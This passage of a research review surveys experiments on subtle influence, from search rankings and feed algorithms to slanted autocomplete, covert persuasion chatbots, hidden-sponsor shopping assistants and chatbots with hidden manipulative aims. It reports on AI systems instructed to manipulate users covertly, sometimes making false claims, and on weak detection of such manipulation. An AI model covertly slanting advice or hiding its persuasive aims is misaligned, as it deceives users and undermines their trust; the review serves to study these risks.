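The message also seems to have affected people whose friends saw it. Bond and colleagues ranked each pair of Facebook friends by how often they interacted and counted the top fifth as close friends, about ten per user. For each close friend who received the message with pictures, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Messages to other friends had no detectable effect. Because people have several close friends, this indirect effect accounts for most of the extra votes that Bond and colleagues attribute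 to the message.

The indirect effect is less certain than the direct one. When the researchers simulated the experiment with no real influence between friends, 95% of the results fell between −0.181 and 0.174, so the estimate of 0.224 is not far outside the range expected by chance. An effect that large would also mean that showing the message to one close friend has more than half the effect of showing it to the person herself, which seems high.

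Facebook ran a similar experiment during the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) analyzed it using 15 million matched voting records. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to see the messages and 73.91% among those assigned to see none, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Accounting for who had voted in 2010 made the estimate more precise and raised it to 0.24 percentage points (interval 0.03 to 0.44). These figures include people who never logged in that day. Adjusting for them gives an effect of about 0.35 points, close to the 2010 result.

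Each close friend who received the banner at the top of the feed raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 percentage points, less than half the 2010 estimate. Stories lower in the feed about friends who had voted had no detectable effect on the friends of the people who received them. The experiments in two elections therefore support a direct effect of a few tenths of a percentage point and an additional effect, of uncertain size, through close friends.

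### Biased search results

Experiments with a mock search engine have produced much larger effects. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported that biased rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. They ran five experiments with a total of 4,556 participants in the United States and India.

Epstein and colleagues' 2017 replication used the same procedure with the 2015 British election. Participants read short, neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use the search engine before answering again. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, listed on five pages of results. Some participants saw the pages most favorable to Cameron first, others saw the reverse order, and a control group saw results that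 alternated between the candidates.

The number of people who chose the favored candidate rose by 39.0% after the search, compared with 37.1% in the original experiment. Both percentages are relative to the number who chose that candidate before the search. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) gives the underlying counts for an experiment about whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous. Before searching, 124 of 246 people held the view that their results would favor, and afterwards 155 did, an increase of 25.0%, or 12.6 percentage points. If half of the participants started out preferring the favored candidate, an increase of 39% would be 19.5 points. Even in percentage points, these shifts are around ten times the average effect of a government nudge.

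The share of participants who noticed the bias depended on the experiment's design. Communications of the ACM reports that between 0% and 25% detected it in the 2015 experiments, some of which disguised the bias. *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections* (Epstein, 2016) reports that 99.5% of participants in India showed no awareness of it. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, which did not disguise the bias, 38.2% noticed it. Epstein and Li asked only whether anything had bothered people, because asking directly about bias can suggest the idea. Participants who saw the bias but did not mind it would therefore have counted as unaware.

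Noticing the bias did not by itself protect people. In an American experiment with over 2,000 participants, the 8.6% who recognized the bias shifted further than the rest, perhaps because people who read the results closely were more likely to both notice the bias and be influenced by it. Explicit warnings worked better. In the 2017 study, a banner saying that the results were biased reduced the increase from 39.0% to 22.1%, and labeling each result with the candidate it favored reduced it to 13.8%, about a third of its original size. More than half of the effect thus depended on people not knowing about the bias.

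Several features of these experiments make large shifts more likely than in a real campaign. Participants often knew little about the candidates. The 2017 study recruited people in 39 countries to judge a British election, and Epstein and Li excluded anyone with strong beliefs about the topic. Participants had only one source of information, with no debates, rival advertisements or discussions with relatives. They stated a preference within minutes of reading, whereas a voter has days or weeks to forget an article or read a different one.

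The experiment in India comes closest to answering these objections, because it recruited 2,150 undecided voters during the 2014 election and used the actual candidates. The effect was smaller, with NDTV reporting at the time that biased rankings drew around 12% of votes toward the favored candidate. If that is also a relative increase, and each of the three candidates began with a third of the support, the shift was about 4 points. According to Communications of the ACM, voters who knew less were easier to influence, which also suggests that the larger shifts depend partly on unfamiliarity.

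The effect has held up much better than social priming did. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) includes a standard version of the experiment with 208 people and an increase of 44.1%. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) reports that shifts grow with repeated exposure to similarly biased content. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), the 13th study in the same series, proposes that the effect is strong because most searches are for simple facts and the correct answer is almost always at the top. People learn to trust high-ranking results and carry that trust over to questions that have no single correct answer. But Epstein and his collaborators produced much of this evidence with similar methods, so the agreement between studies is weak evidence about real elections.

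Epstein has nevertheless claimed that Google has been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections. The experiments do not support this claim, which would also require evidence that Google's results consistently favored one side and that the shift in preferences lasted until people voted.

### Changing people's real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content. But the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Related experiments that changed how much people saw from like-minded sources found no effect on attitudes either.

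Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects, and neither needed the company's cooperation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and marked posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved marked posts down some participants' feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added marked posts from other participants' feeds.

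This is a good test of a subtle change, at least for the group whose hostile posts were moved down. One of the researchers told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything", and people who scrolled far enough could still find the posts. A 2024 draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that 74.2% of participants, asked afterwards, had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and that others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

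In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either X's own algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for an average of seven weeks. Participants knew which setting they were using, but probably not what kinds of posts it favored. The algorithm reorders posts and also adds some from accounts the user does not follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organizations.

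The table gives the main results. Gauthier and colleagues report no intervals for the three smallest effects, so those are approximations from the p-values.

| Study and change | Length | Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi: hostile posts moved down | 1 week | Warmth toward the other party, 0 to 100 | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Piccardi: hostile posts added | 1 week | Warmth toward the other party, 0 to 100 | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
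| Gauthier: algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Conservative views on policy and news, in standard deviations | +0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Gauthier: algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Share who call investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | 0.8 to 10.2 |
| Gauthier: algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Partisanship and polarization, in standard deviations | −0.004 | −0.04 to 0.03 |
| Gauthier: algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | Conservative views on policy and news, in standard deviations | +0.02 | −0.03 to 0.06 |
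| Gauthier: algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | Share who call investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | −1.0 point | −3.6 to 1.6 |

Both of Piccardi's results only just reach statistical significance, but if neither change had any effect, two results this strong in the predicted directions would occur only about once in 3,000 attempts. The effects are probably real but somewhat smaller than reported, because each experiment could detect only a shift of about 2 degrees or more. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to three or more years of rising hostility between American parties, which implies that the average rating falls by only about 0.7 degrees a year. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the effects have a Cohen's d of a little over 0.1.

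Some of the effects were also short-lived. Moving hostile posts down reduced people's anger while they were scrolling by about 5 points out of 100, and adding hostile posts raised it by about the same amount. In the survey after the experiment, neither change had a detectable effect on emotions.

### Why the feed experiments disagree

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that turning an algorithm off does not undo the effect of turning it on. In their experiment, 11.7% of people who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those accounts remain in a person's feed after the algorithm is turned off. The 2020 experiments took the algorithm away from people who had already used it for years, so they could have missed its earlier influence. Quitting the platform also removes the accounts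 people follow from view, which may be why an experiment that paid people to leave Facebook in 2018 did reduce polarization.

The interval for switching the algorithm off excludes a reversal even a third as large as the effect of switching it on, which supports this explanation. But the two comparisons involved different people. The 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed had to choose it deliberately, and they were older and better educated than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues found that these measured differences did not explain the result, but they acknowledge that unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control, might.

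Persistence cannot be the whole explanation, because Piccardi's participants were also used to X's algorithm, and moving hostile posts down still affected them within a week. A likely reason is that his team made a large change to one kind of content. Participants whose feeds had hostile posts moved down saw such posts 91% less than the control group did. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

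The outcomes differed too. The Gauthier team told the University of St.Gallen that opinions on current issues may be easier to change than political identities, which could take longer than a few weeks. That fits their results, but in Piccardi's experiment, feelings about the other party changed after seven days. The platform could also matter. X is unusually political, and its algorithm favored one side in 2023, whereas an algorithm that promoted both sides equally might not change average opinions.

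### Effects nobody has measured

The longest of these experiments lasted about three months, while many people have used ranked feeds for more than ten years. Over that time, influence could fade, as the anger did, or grow as people follow new accounts that show them more of the same content. Results from seven weeks therefore can't be reliably extrapolated to a decade.

The experiments also compare a few treated users with untreated users of the same platform. An algorithm that changes what everyone sees can also change what users write, which stories newspapers cover and how politicians campaign. Both groups are exposed to those changes, so comparing the groups does not measure the effect of those changes. The algorithm's total effect could be larger than the experiments suggest, as the voting message's effect on friends illustrates, or smaller if rival campaigns respond.

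None of these experiments searched for the ranking that would change attitudes the most. X's algorithm favors posts that get many likes and replies, and any effect on opinions may be a by-product. Piccardi's team tested one definition of hostile content, chosen in advance from earlier research. A platform could test many ranking rules and survey users to find which one moved their views the most. Detecting a 1-degree shift in warmth would take about 6,400 people per rule if ratings have a standard deviation of 20 degrees. A platform that got survey answers from 100 million users could test about 15,000 rules at once, but nobody has published an estimate of how much the effects of such rules vary.

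## Slanted suggestions and chatbots, compared with open argument

A ranking can only select from existing posts and pages, but a language model writes new text, so its owner can slant the phrases it suggests, the products it recommends and the advice it gives. Users see the text but often don't notice the slant. The effects of hidden slants have ranged from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the setting. The effects of AI that argues openly serve as a baseline for comparison.

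### Writing with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,506 participants in which fewer than 30% detected a writing assistant's bias. Participants wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. They then answered a survey about social media, and 500 independent judges rated the opinions in the posts. The assistant's slant affected both the posts and the writers' attitudes.

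*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (AIhub, 2023) reports that people who wrote with an AI assistant were twice as likely to write a post that agreed with it as people who wrote alone. The posts are weak evidence that people changed their minds, since people may accept a suggestion just to finish sooner. Their survey answers are better evidence, though they gave them right after writing.

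*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger follow-up, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, with 2,582 participants. In the first of two experiments, people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words that favored testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. On a five-point scale, their attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote without suggestions. If answers varied as much as in similar surveys, the effect has a Cohen's d of roughly 0.35, about nine times that of the average government nudge.

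A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes moved less. Some of the effect therefore came from the presentation of the arguments, not just their content. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that presentation can influence opinions. The reason may simply be that people can skim a list, while a suggestion keeps reappearing in the sentence they are trying to write.

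In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance and then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Attitudes again moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Telling people about the bias, either beforehand or afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

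Even the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions shifted toward the assistant's view. This result is less reliable than the main one, because people who refuse every suggestion may differ from the rest, but it suggests that reading the suggestions can be enough to shift someone's view. Interviews and observations in *Reactive Writers* (2026) point to a possible reason. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant offered only ideas from one side. Most people can find something to agree with on both sides of a question like fracking, so a writer can sincerely agree with every sentence of a one-sided essay.

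Nobody knows how long the shift lasts. It might last for some time if people infer their opinions from what they have just written, but it should fade quickly if the suggested arguments are just fresh in their minds when the survey starts.

A slant can also appear without anyone planning it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that heavy use of AI led to almost 70% more essays that took no side. When the researchers asked language models to correct only the grammar of older essays, the models changed the meaning significantly. Mehrotra (2026), in *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions*, reports a similar problem with posts for social media, which AI tools slanted in favor of one side although their instructions were to leave the meaning unchanged. These results concern what the text says, and the writer's own opinion may stay the same.

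### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Someone writing an essay about fracking is already thinking about fracking, but most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this difference matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

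For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The second group also used a chatbot for eight weeks, but an ordinary one, and then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and had a final conversation about autumn.

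The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a mock vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot shifted 1% of votes, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted 21%.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to influence users. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested economic topics to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% of users never saw a mention, and the subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations.

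Rarity explains only part of the difference. Among people who received the argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068, a fifth of the open conversation's. Users who saw basic income mentioned at all saw it in about four conversations on average. The sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. These users may therefore have read about as much on the subject in total as people in the open conversation, but in scattered remarks during conversations about something else.

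The open conversation has one advantage in this comparison, because people answered the survey immediately after it. Among people who had a natural opening for the topic within a day of the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the covert argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. These people were not a random group, however.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that a hidden slant works better when people are already discussing the topic. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media and secretly gave some a version that presented social media favorably. Compared with a balanced version, the slanted one moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is about five times the effect of eight weeks of remarks about basic income, though the topics differ.

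Users also partly noticed the covert campaign. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them (by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations) and were slightly less willing to keep using it. They did not send noticeably fewer messages, so the commercial cost is uncertain.

### Hidden sponsors

People who ask a shopping assistant for a recommendation bring up the subject themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalog of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people with no preference for sponsored books would pick one about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and others a chatbot based on one of five leading language models.

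| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

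The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

The changes in the first two rows were clearly subtle, since only the order differed. Putting sponsored books at the top of the search results had no detectable effect, while putting them first in the chatbot's list raised their share by about 7 percentage points over chance. The effect was larger in the last row, where a chatbot trying to hide its influence raised the share by almost 21 points (a d of about 0.5), and only 14.6% of its users reported any bias.

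The hidden approach was still 14.8 points weaker than the labeled one in a randomized comparison. Models told to be discreet wrote only 29 more words about a sponsored book than about an ordinary one, compared with 64 more when the sponsorship was labeled. Sponsored books did best when the chatbot expressed doubts about the alternatives or described them flatly, although Salvi and colleagues did not randomly assign these tactics. A lack of enthusiasm for an unfamiliar book is harder to notice than lavish praise. The chatbots also occasionally made false claims about sponsored books, which is deception rather than a subtle change.

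The choice of book mattered little to most participants. When the researchers offered them a $1 bonus instead of the book, more than 60% took the dollar, even though the average book cost $7.40. Participants the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others did. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as genuine conviction, but it could also mean that people found one book about as good as another.

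The labels reduced the sponsored share by only 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Warnings worked better in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT became less persuasive about economic policy when people had first read that its training data favored the opposing party. Perhaps warnings help most when, unlike the word "Sponsored" on a novel, they give people a reason to distrust the source.

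### Advice with a hidden aim

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden manipulative aims moved people toward harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Chatbots that had only the hidden aim were nearly as effective as those that also used explicit psychological tactics, so most of the harm apparently came from the slanted advice itself.

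Shen and colleagues studied whether software could recognize such influence. They had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing, and measured how far a related belief moved. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as promoting risky investments or making the user depend on it. Existing tools for detecting manipulation were of little use in judging how far beliefs moved. Only one of nine scores had a statistically significant correlation with the size of the change, and that correlation was 0.14.

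Language models that read the conversation and predicted the change did much better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Adding information about the user's personality and background made little difference. A company could use predictions like these to train a more influential chatbot, and a safety filter that looked only for manipulative language might not flag it.

### How far open argument moves people

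The largest study of open persuasion by AI is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Leading models typically moved the average rating by around 9 to 12 points on this scale, which does not mean that 9 to 12% of people changed sides.

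A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people's views by 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for a 200-word argument written by the same model. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

Hackenburg's team tried several ways to make the models more persuasive. Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The best instructions, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, raised it by as much as 27%. Storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values were less effective. Personalizing the arguments added only 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5, and no method of doing so added more than 1 point.

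One form of post-training worked like the searches for the best variant of a web page. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for models with openly available weights, but only 0.6 for leading commercial models. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies were too similar for choosing among them to help much.

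### Debaters, canvassers and the speed of writing

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans in seven studies published by May 2025, many of which used short messages or older models. Newer models have since beaten much stronger opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted by text with either an AI or a human who was trying to change their minds, and weren't told which it was.

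| Persuader | Effect on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The AI's effect was still about 12.9 points, 4.6 more than their 8.3. Coaching with the same AI reduced the gap to 4.1 points.

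The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Nobody varied the number of claims separately from length and speed, so the cause could be something else about long, fast replies. Still, participants who talked to the restricted AI gave it lower ratings mainly for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and less so for enjoyment or feeling understood.

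AI also increased donations more than professional canvassers did. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised money for the same charity, though they might have done better by voice or in person.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

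### Do larger models persuade better?

Persuasiveness seems to grow slowly with model size, so today's experiments may not soon be out of date. In the 2025 study, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added about 1.6 points. On that trend, a model with 100 times the training compute of the leading models of early 2025 would move people by 13.8 points instead of 10.6.

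Post-training can change how persuasive a model is. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. The newer one was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. Across commercial models, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness, though their estimate was very uncertain. The 2026 models had effects of 13 to 14 points, but they were tested on different issues, so comparing the two studies cannot show how much of the increase came from better models.

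The trend also concerns open argument. A more capable model might be better at fitting a slanted remark into a conversation about holiday plans, or at judging which users would notice. In the bookshop experiment, the five models did not differ significantly in any condition, but all were leading models, so little can be inferred from this about much weaker or stronger ones.

### Does visible information beat hidden technique?

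The largest gains in these experiments came when a model gave people a lot of information on a subject they were already discussing. Adapting the argument to the listener's personality or background added little. Within single experiments, hiding the influence also weakened it. The covert political chatbot had a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, and the discreet bookseller sold fewer sponsored books than the labeled one. A persuader who must avoid suspicion has to say less, which seems to remove most of what makes AI persuasive.

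The autocomplete experiment is an exception, because the same arguments worked better as suggestions than as a list shown openly. But a list is a weak form of open persuasion, and nobody compared the suggestions with a nine-minute conversation.

In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2026 study, how often a persuader made false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People in these conversations knew they were hearing an argument but could not tell which parts were untrue or what the model had left out. Some of the power of open argument may therefore come from errors and omissions that people do not notice.

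Open persuasion is also tested under easier conditions. Survey companies pay people to read and reply for several minutes, which few users would choose to do on their own. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for one week in September 2026. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, though congressional elections were weeks away. When users ask shopping questions, a hidden persuader has their attention without paying them.

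The most serious weakness in the comparison is that researchers have put far more work into optimizing open argument than covert persuasion. Hackenburg's team trained one of its models on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. Velez's team tested its secret instructions carefully beforehand but did not train a model to persuade covertly. Salvi's team just told ordinary models to be subtle.

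If training improved covert persuasion by 51%, the largest gain found for open argument, the political chatbot's effect would rise from 0.034 to 0.051 standard deviations, a seventh of the effect of one open conversation. In the bookshop, the discreet chatbot's 21-point gain would become about 31 points, so 51% of people would choose a sponsored book, almost as many as with the labeled chatbot. Covert methods are less developed, so they could improve by more than 51%. But the political chatbot would need a tenfold improvement to match an open conversation, while the discreet bookshop chatbot is already close to the labeled one.

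## How small effects add up across people and time

Small effects can add up across people, when one small effect acts on millions of them, or across time, when many small effects act on one person over months or years. A slanted AI answer that changes one vote in 1,000 could decide a close election while having almost no influence on any particular voter. Strong influence over one person would require the effects on that person to accumulate, and whether they do is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

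### One effect on many voters

The total effect across people is the number reached multiplied by the average effect on each person. Suppose a slanted system reaches half of the 10 million voters in an election, and 0.4% of those it reaches, or 20,000 people, switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. The slant changes the winner only if the margin would otherwise have been smaller than that.

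The slant has more chances to change a result in a legislative election, because it pushes every race in the same direction. Suppose one party's margins in 435 seats range evenly from a 30-point loss to a 30-point win. Shifting every margin 0.4 points toward that party would win it about three more seats, enough to change which party holds the majority only if the two were almost tied in seats.

The uncertain number in this calculation is the 0.4%. Election campaigns are the best evidence for it, although they persuade openly. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analyzed 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In the earlier experiments, mail, phone calls, canvassing and ads in the last two months before a general election raised support for a candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.29 to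 0.55). Their best guess is that contact persuades about one voter in 800, and at most one in 175. The 0.4% is one in 250, which is possible but about three times their best guess. At 0.13%, the margin would move by 13,000 votes instead of 40,000.

An older explanation for such weak results is that rival campaigns cancel each other out. Kalla and Broockman reject it because researchers chose at random which voters to contact, and the opposing campaign did not know which ones they had chosen. Contacted and uncontacted voters therefore heard about equally from the other side, so any effect of the extra contact should still have been visible. Kalla and Broockman think voters are hard to move because people mostly choose by party label and have already heard the arguments by the time a canvasser arrives.

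The total effect still depends on how rivals react. If one side found a message that worked on everyone, the other side would probably respond. A hidden slant in a chatbot's answers might go unanswered because opponents had not noticed it, but it would still have to compete with party loyalty and everything else voters hear.

Campaign contact works better when voters have no party label to rely on. In campaigns over ballot measures, it moved votes by an average of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). The average for primaries was 4.5 points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. An effect of 3.2 points on half of the voters would move the margin by 3.2 points, eight times as much as in the first example. A slanted chatbot would therefore be more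 dangerous in a vote on an obscure tax measure than in a presidential election.

### Whole campaigns instead of single contacts

Most of these experiments tested one extra letter or visit. A pollster quoted in Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, compared this to judging the health effects of potato chips by feeding people one chip. Kalla and Broockman also accept that many effects too small to detect could add up to a meaningful effect.

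Aggarwal and colleagues tested a much larger dose on 2 million voters in five battleground states. In 2020, the left-leaning group Acronym spent $8.9 million on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden, leaving out a randomly chosen control group. Over eight months, the targeted voters received an average of 754 ad impressions, at a cost of $4.46 per voter according to the study's errata. Their turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower than the control group's (interval for the difference −0.30 to 0.17).

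The ads may have affected the two sides differently. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. Across these roughly one million people, the two changes would together amount to about 3,600 votes if everyone who voted chose the candidate they leaned toward. But the difference between the groups is barely statistically significant, and the researchers had planned to compare registered Democrats and Republicans but lacked party registration for most voters. They also could not measure whom people voted for, so the experiment does not directly test persuasion.

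In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) hid political ads from randomly chosen participants for the last six weeks before the 2020 election. The experiment included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users who kept the ads saw an average of 132. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or votes. For polarization, the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations, about as much as American polarization has grown every two years since 1978.

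The result for votes is less precise. Allcott and colleagues counted a Trump vote as 1 and a Biden vote as −1, and they could rule out effects above 0.027 from removing all political ads. They label this figure as percentage points, but it equals 2.7 points of margin on their scale. They could easily have missed an effect of 0.4 points. The ads were also poorly suited to changing minds, because most people saw presidential ads from the party they already supported, and almost half of those ads asked for money.

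A small effect can still justify the cost of an ad. According to a research brief for the Cato Institute, $1,000 of extra advertising gained a party at most 30 net votes, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 votes for television. The true figure could be far below 30, but even a few votes per $1,000 would make the ads competitive.

Other studies of online ads have found different results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), in *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, randomized ads by ZIP code in Florida's 2018 elections and found very small effects, although people saw the ads more than 1.1 million times. Petrova (2026), in *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*, describes a study of undisclosed ads from 2016 that discouraged voting. People who saw them were less likely to vote than people who did not. Because the ads targeted particular demographic groups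 and were not randomly assigned, part of that gap may have existed without them.

### Repeated influence on one person

For one person, the total depends on how much of each push lasts until the next. Suppose every push adds an effect a, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives from one push to the next. After n pushes, the total is

a × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r),

which approaches a/(1 − r) as the pushes continue. If each push adds 0.1 standard deviations and half of the effect survives, the total never exceeds 0.2. If 90% survives, it approaches 1.0. For a choice that 10% of people would make anyway, that is the difference between raising the share to 14% and raising it to 39%.

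The surviving share depends on how often people are pushed. In the British experiments with political chatbots, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect faded at a steady rate, the limits would be as follows.

| Time between pushes | Share that survives | Limit, as a multiple of one push |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| One week | 0.81 | 5.2 |
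| One day | 0.97 | 33 |

Daily use therefore gives a chatbot or feed a large advantage over a canvasser who visits once a month. A daily effect of 0.01 standard deviations would eventually add up to 0.33, almost as much as the 0.36 from the single open conversation about basic income.

Effects on opinion probably do not fade at a steady rate, though. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would remain after five months. In the contest between AI and elite debaters, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The topics and models differed, but the two results together suggest that most of an effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer. If part of every push were permanent, fading would not limit the total effect, which would keep growing until no one could be persuaded any further.

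The formula also assumes that people keep receiving relevant pushes. The eight-week covert chatbot experiment comes closest to testing this directly. Its total effect was tiny, partly because the subject seldom came up. A company can send a reminder every day, but it can't easily get someone to discuss the same policy every day without making the attempt to influence them obvious.

### How quickly persuasion fades

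Kalla and Broockman found four campaigns in which researchers had measured the same voters soon after contact and again nearer the election. In three of them, researchers also tested the same kind of contact late in the campaign. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
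| TV ads, race for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislative special election | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

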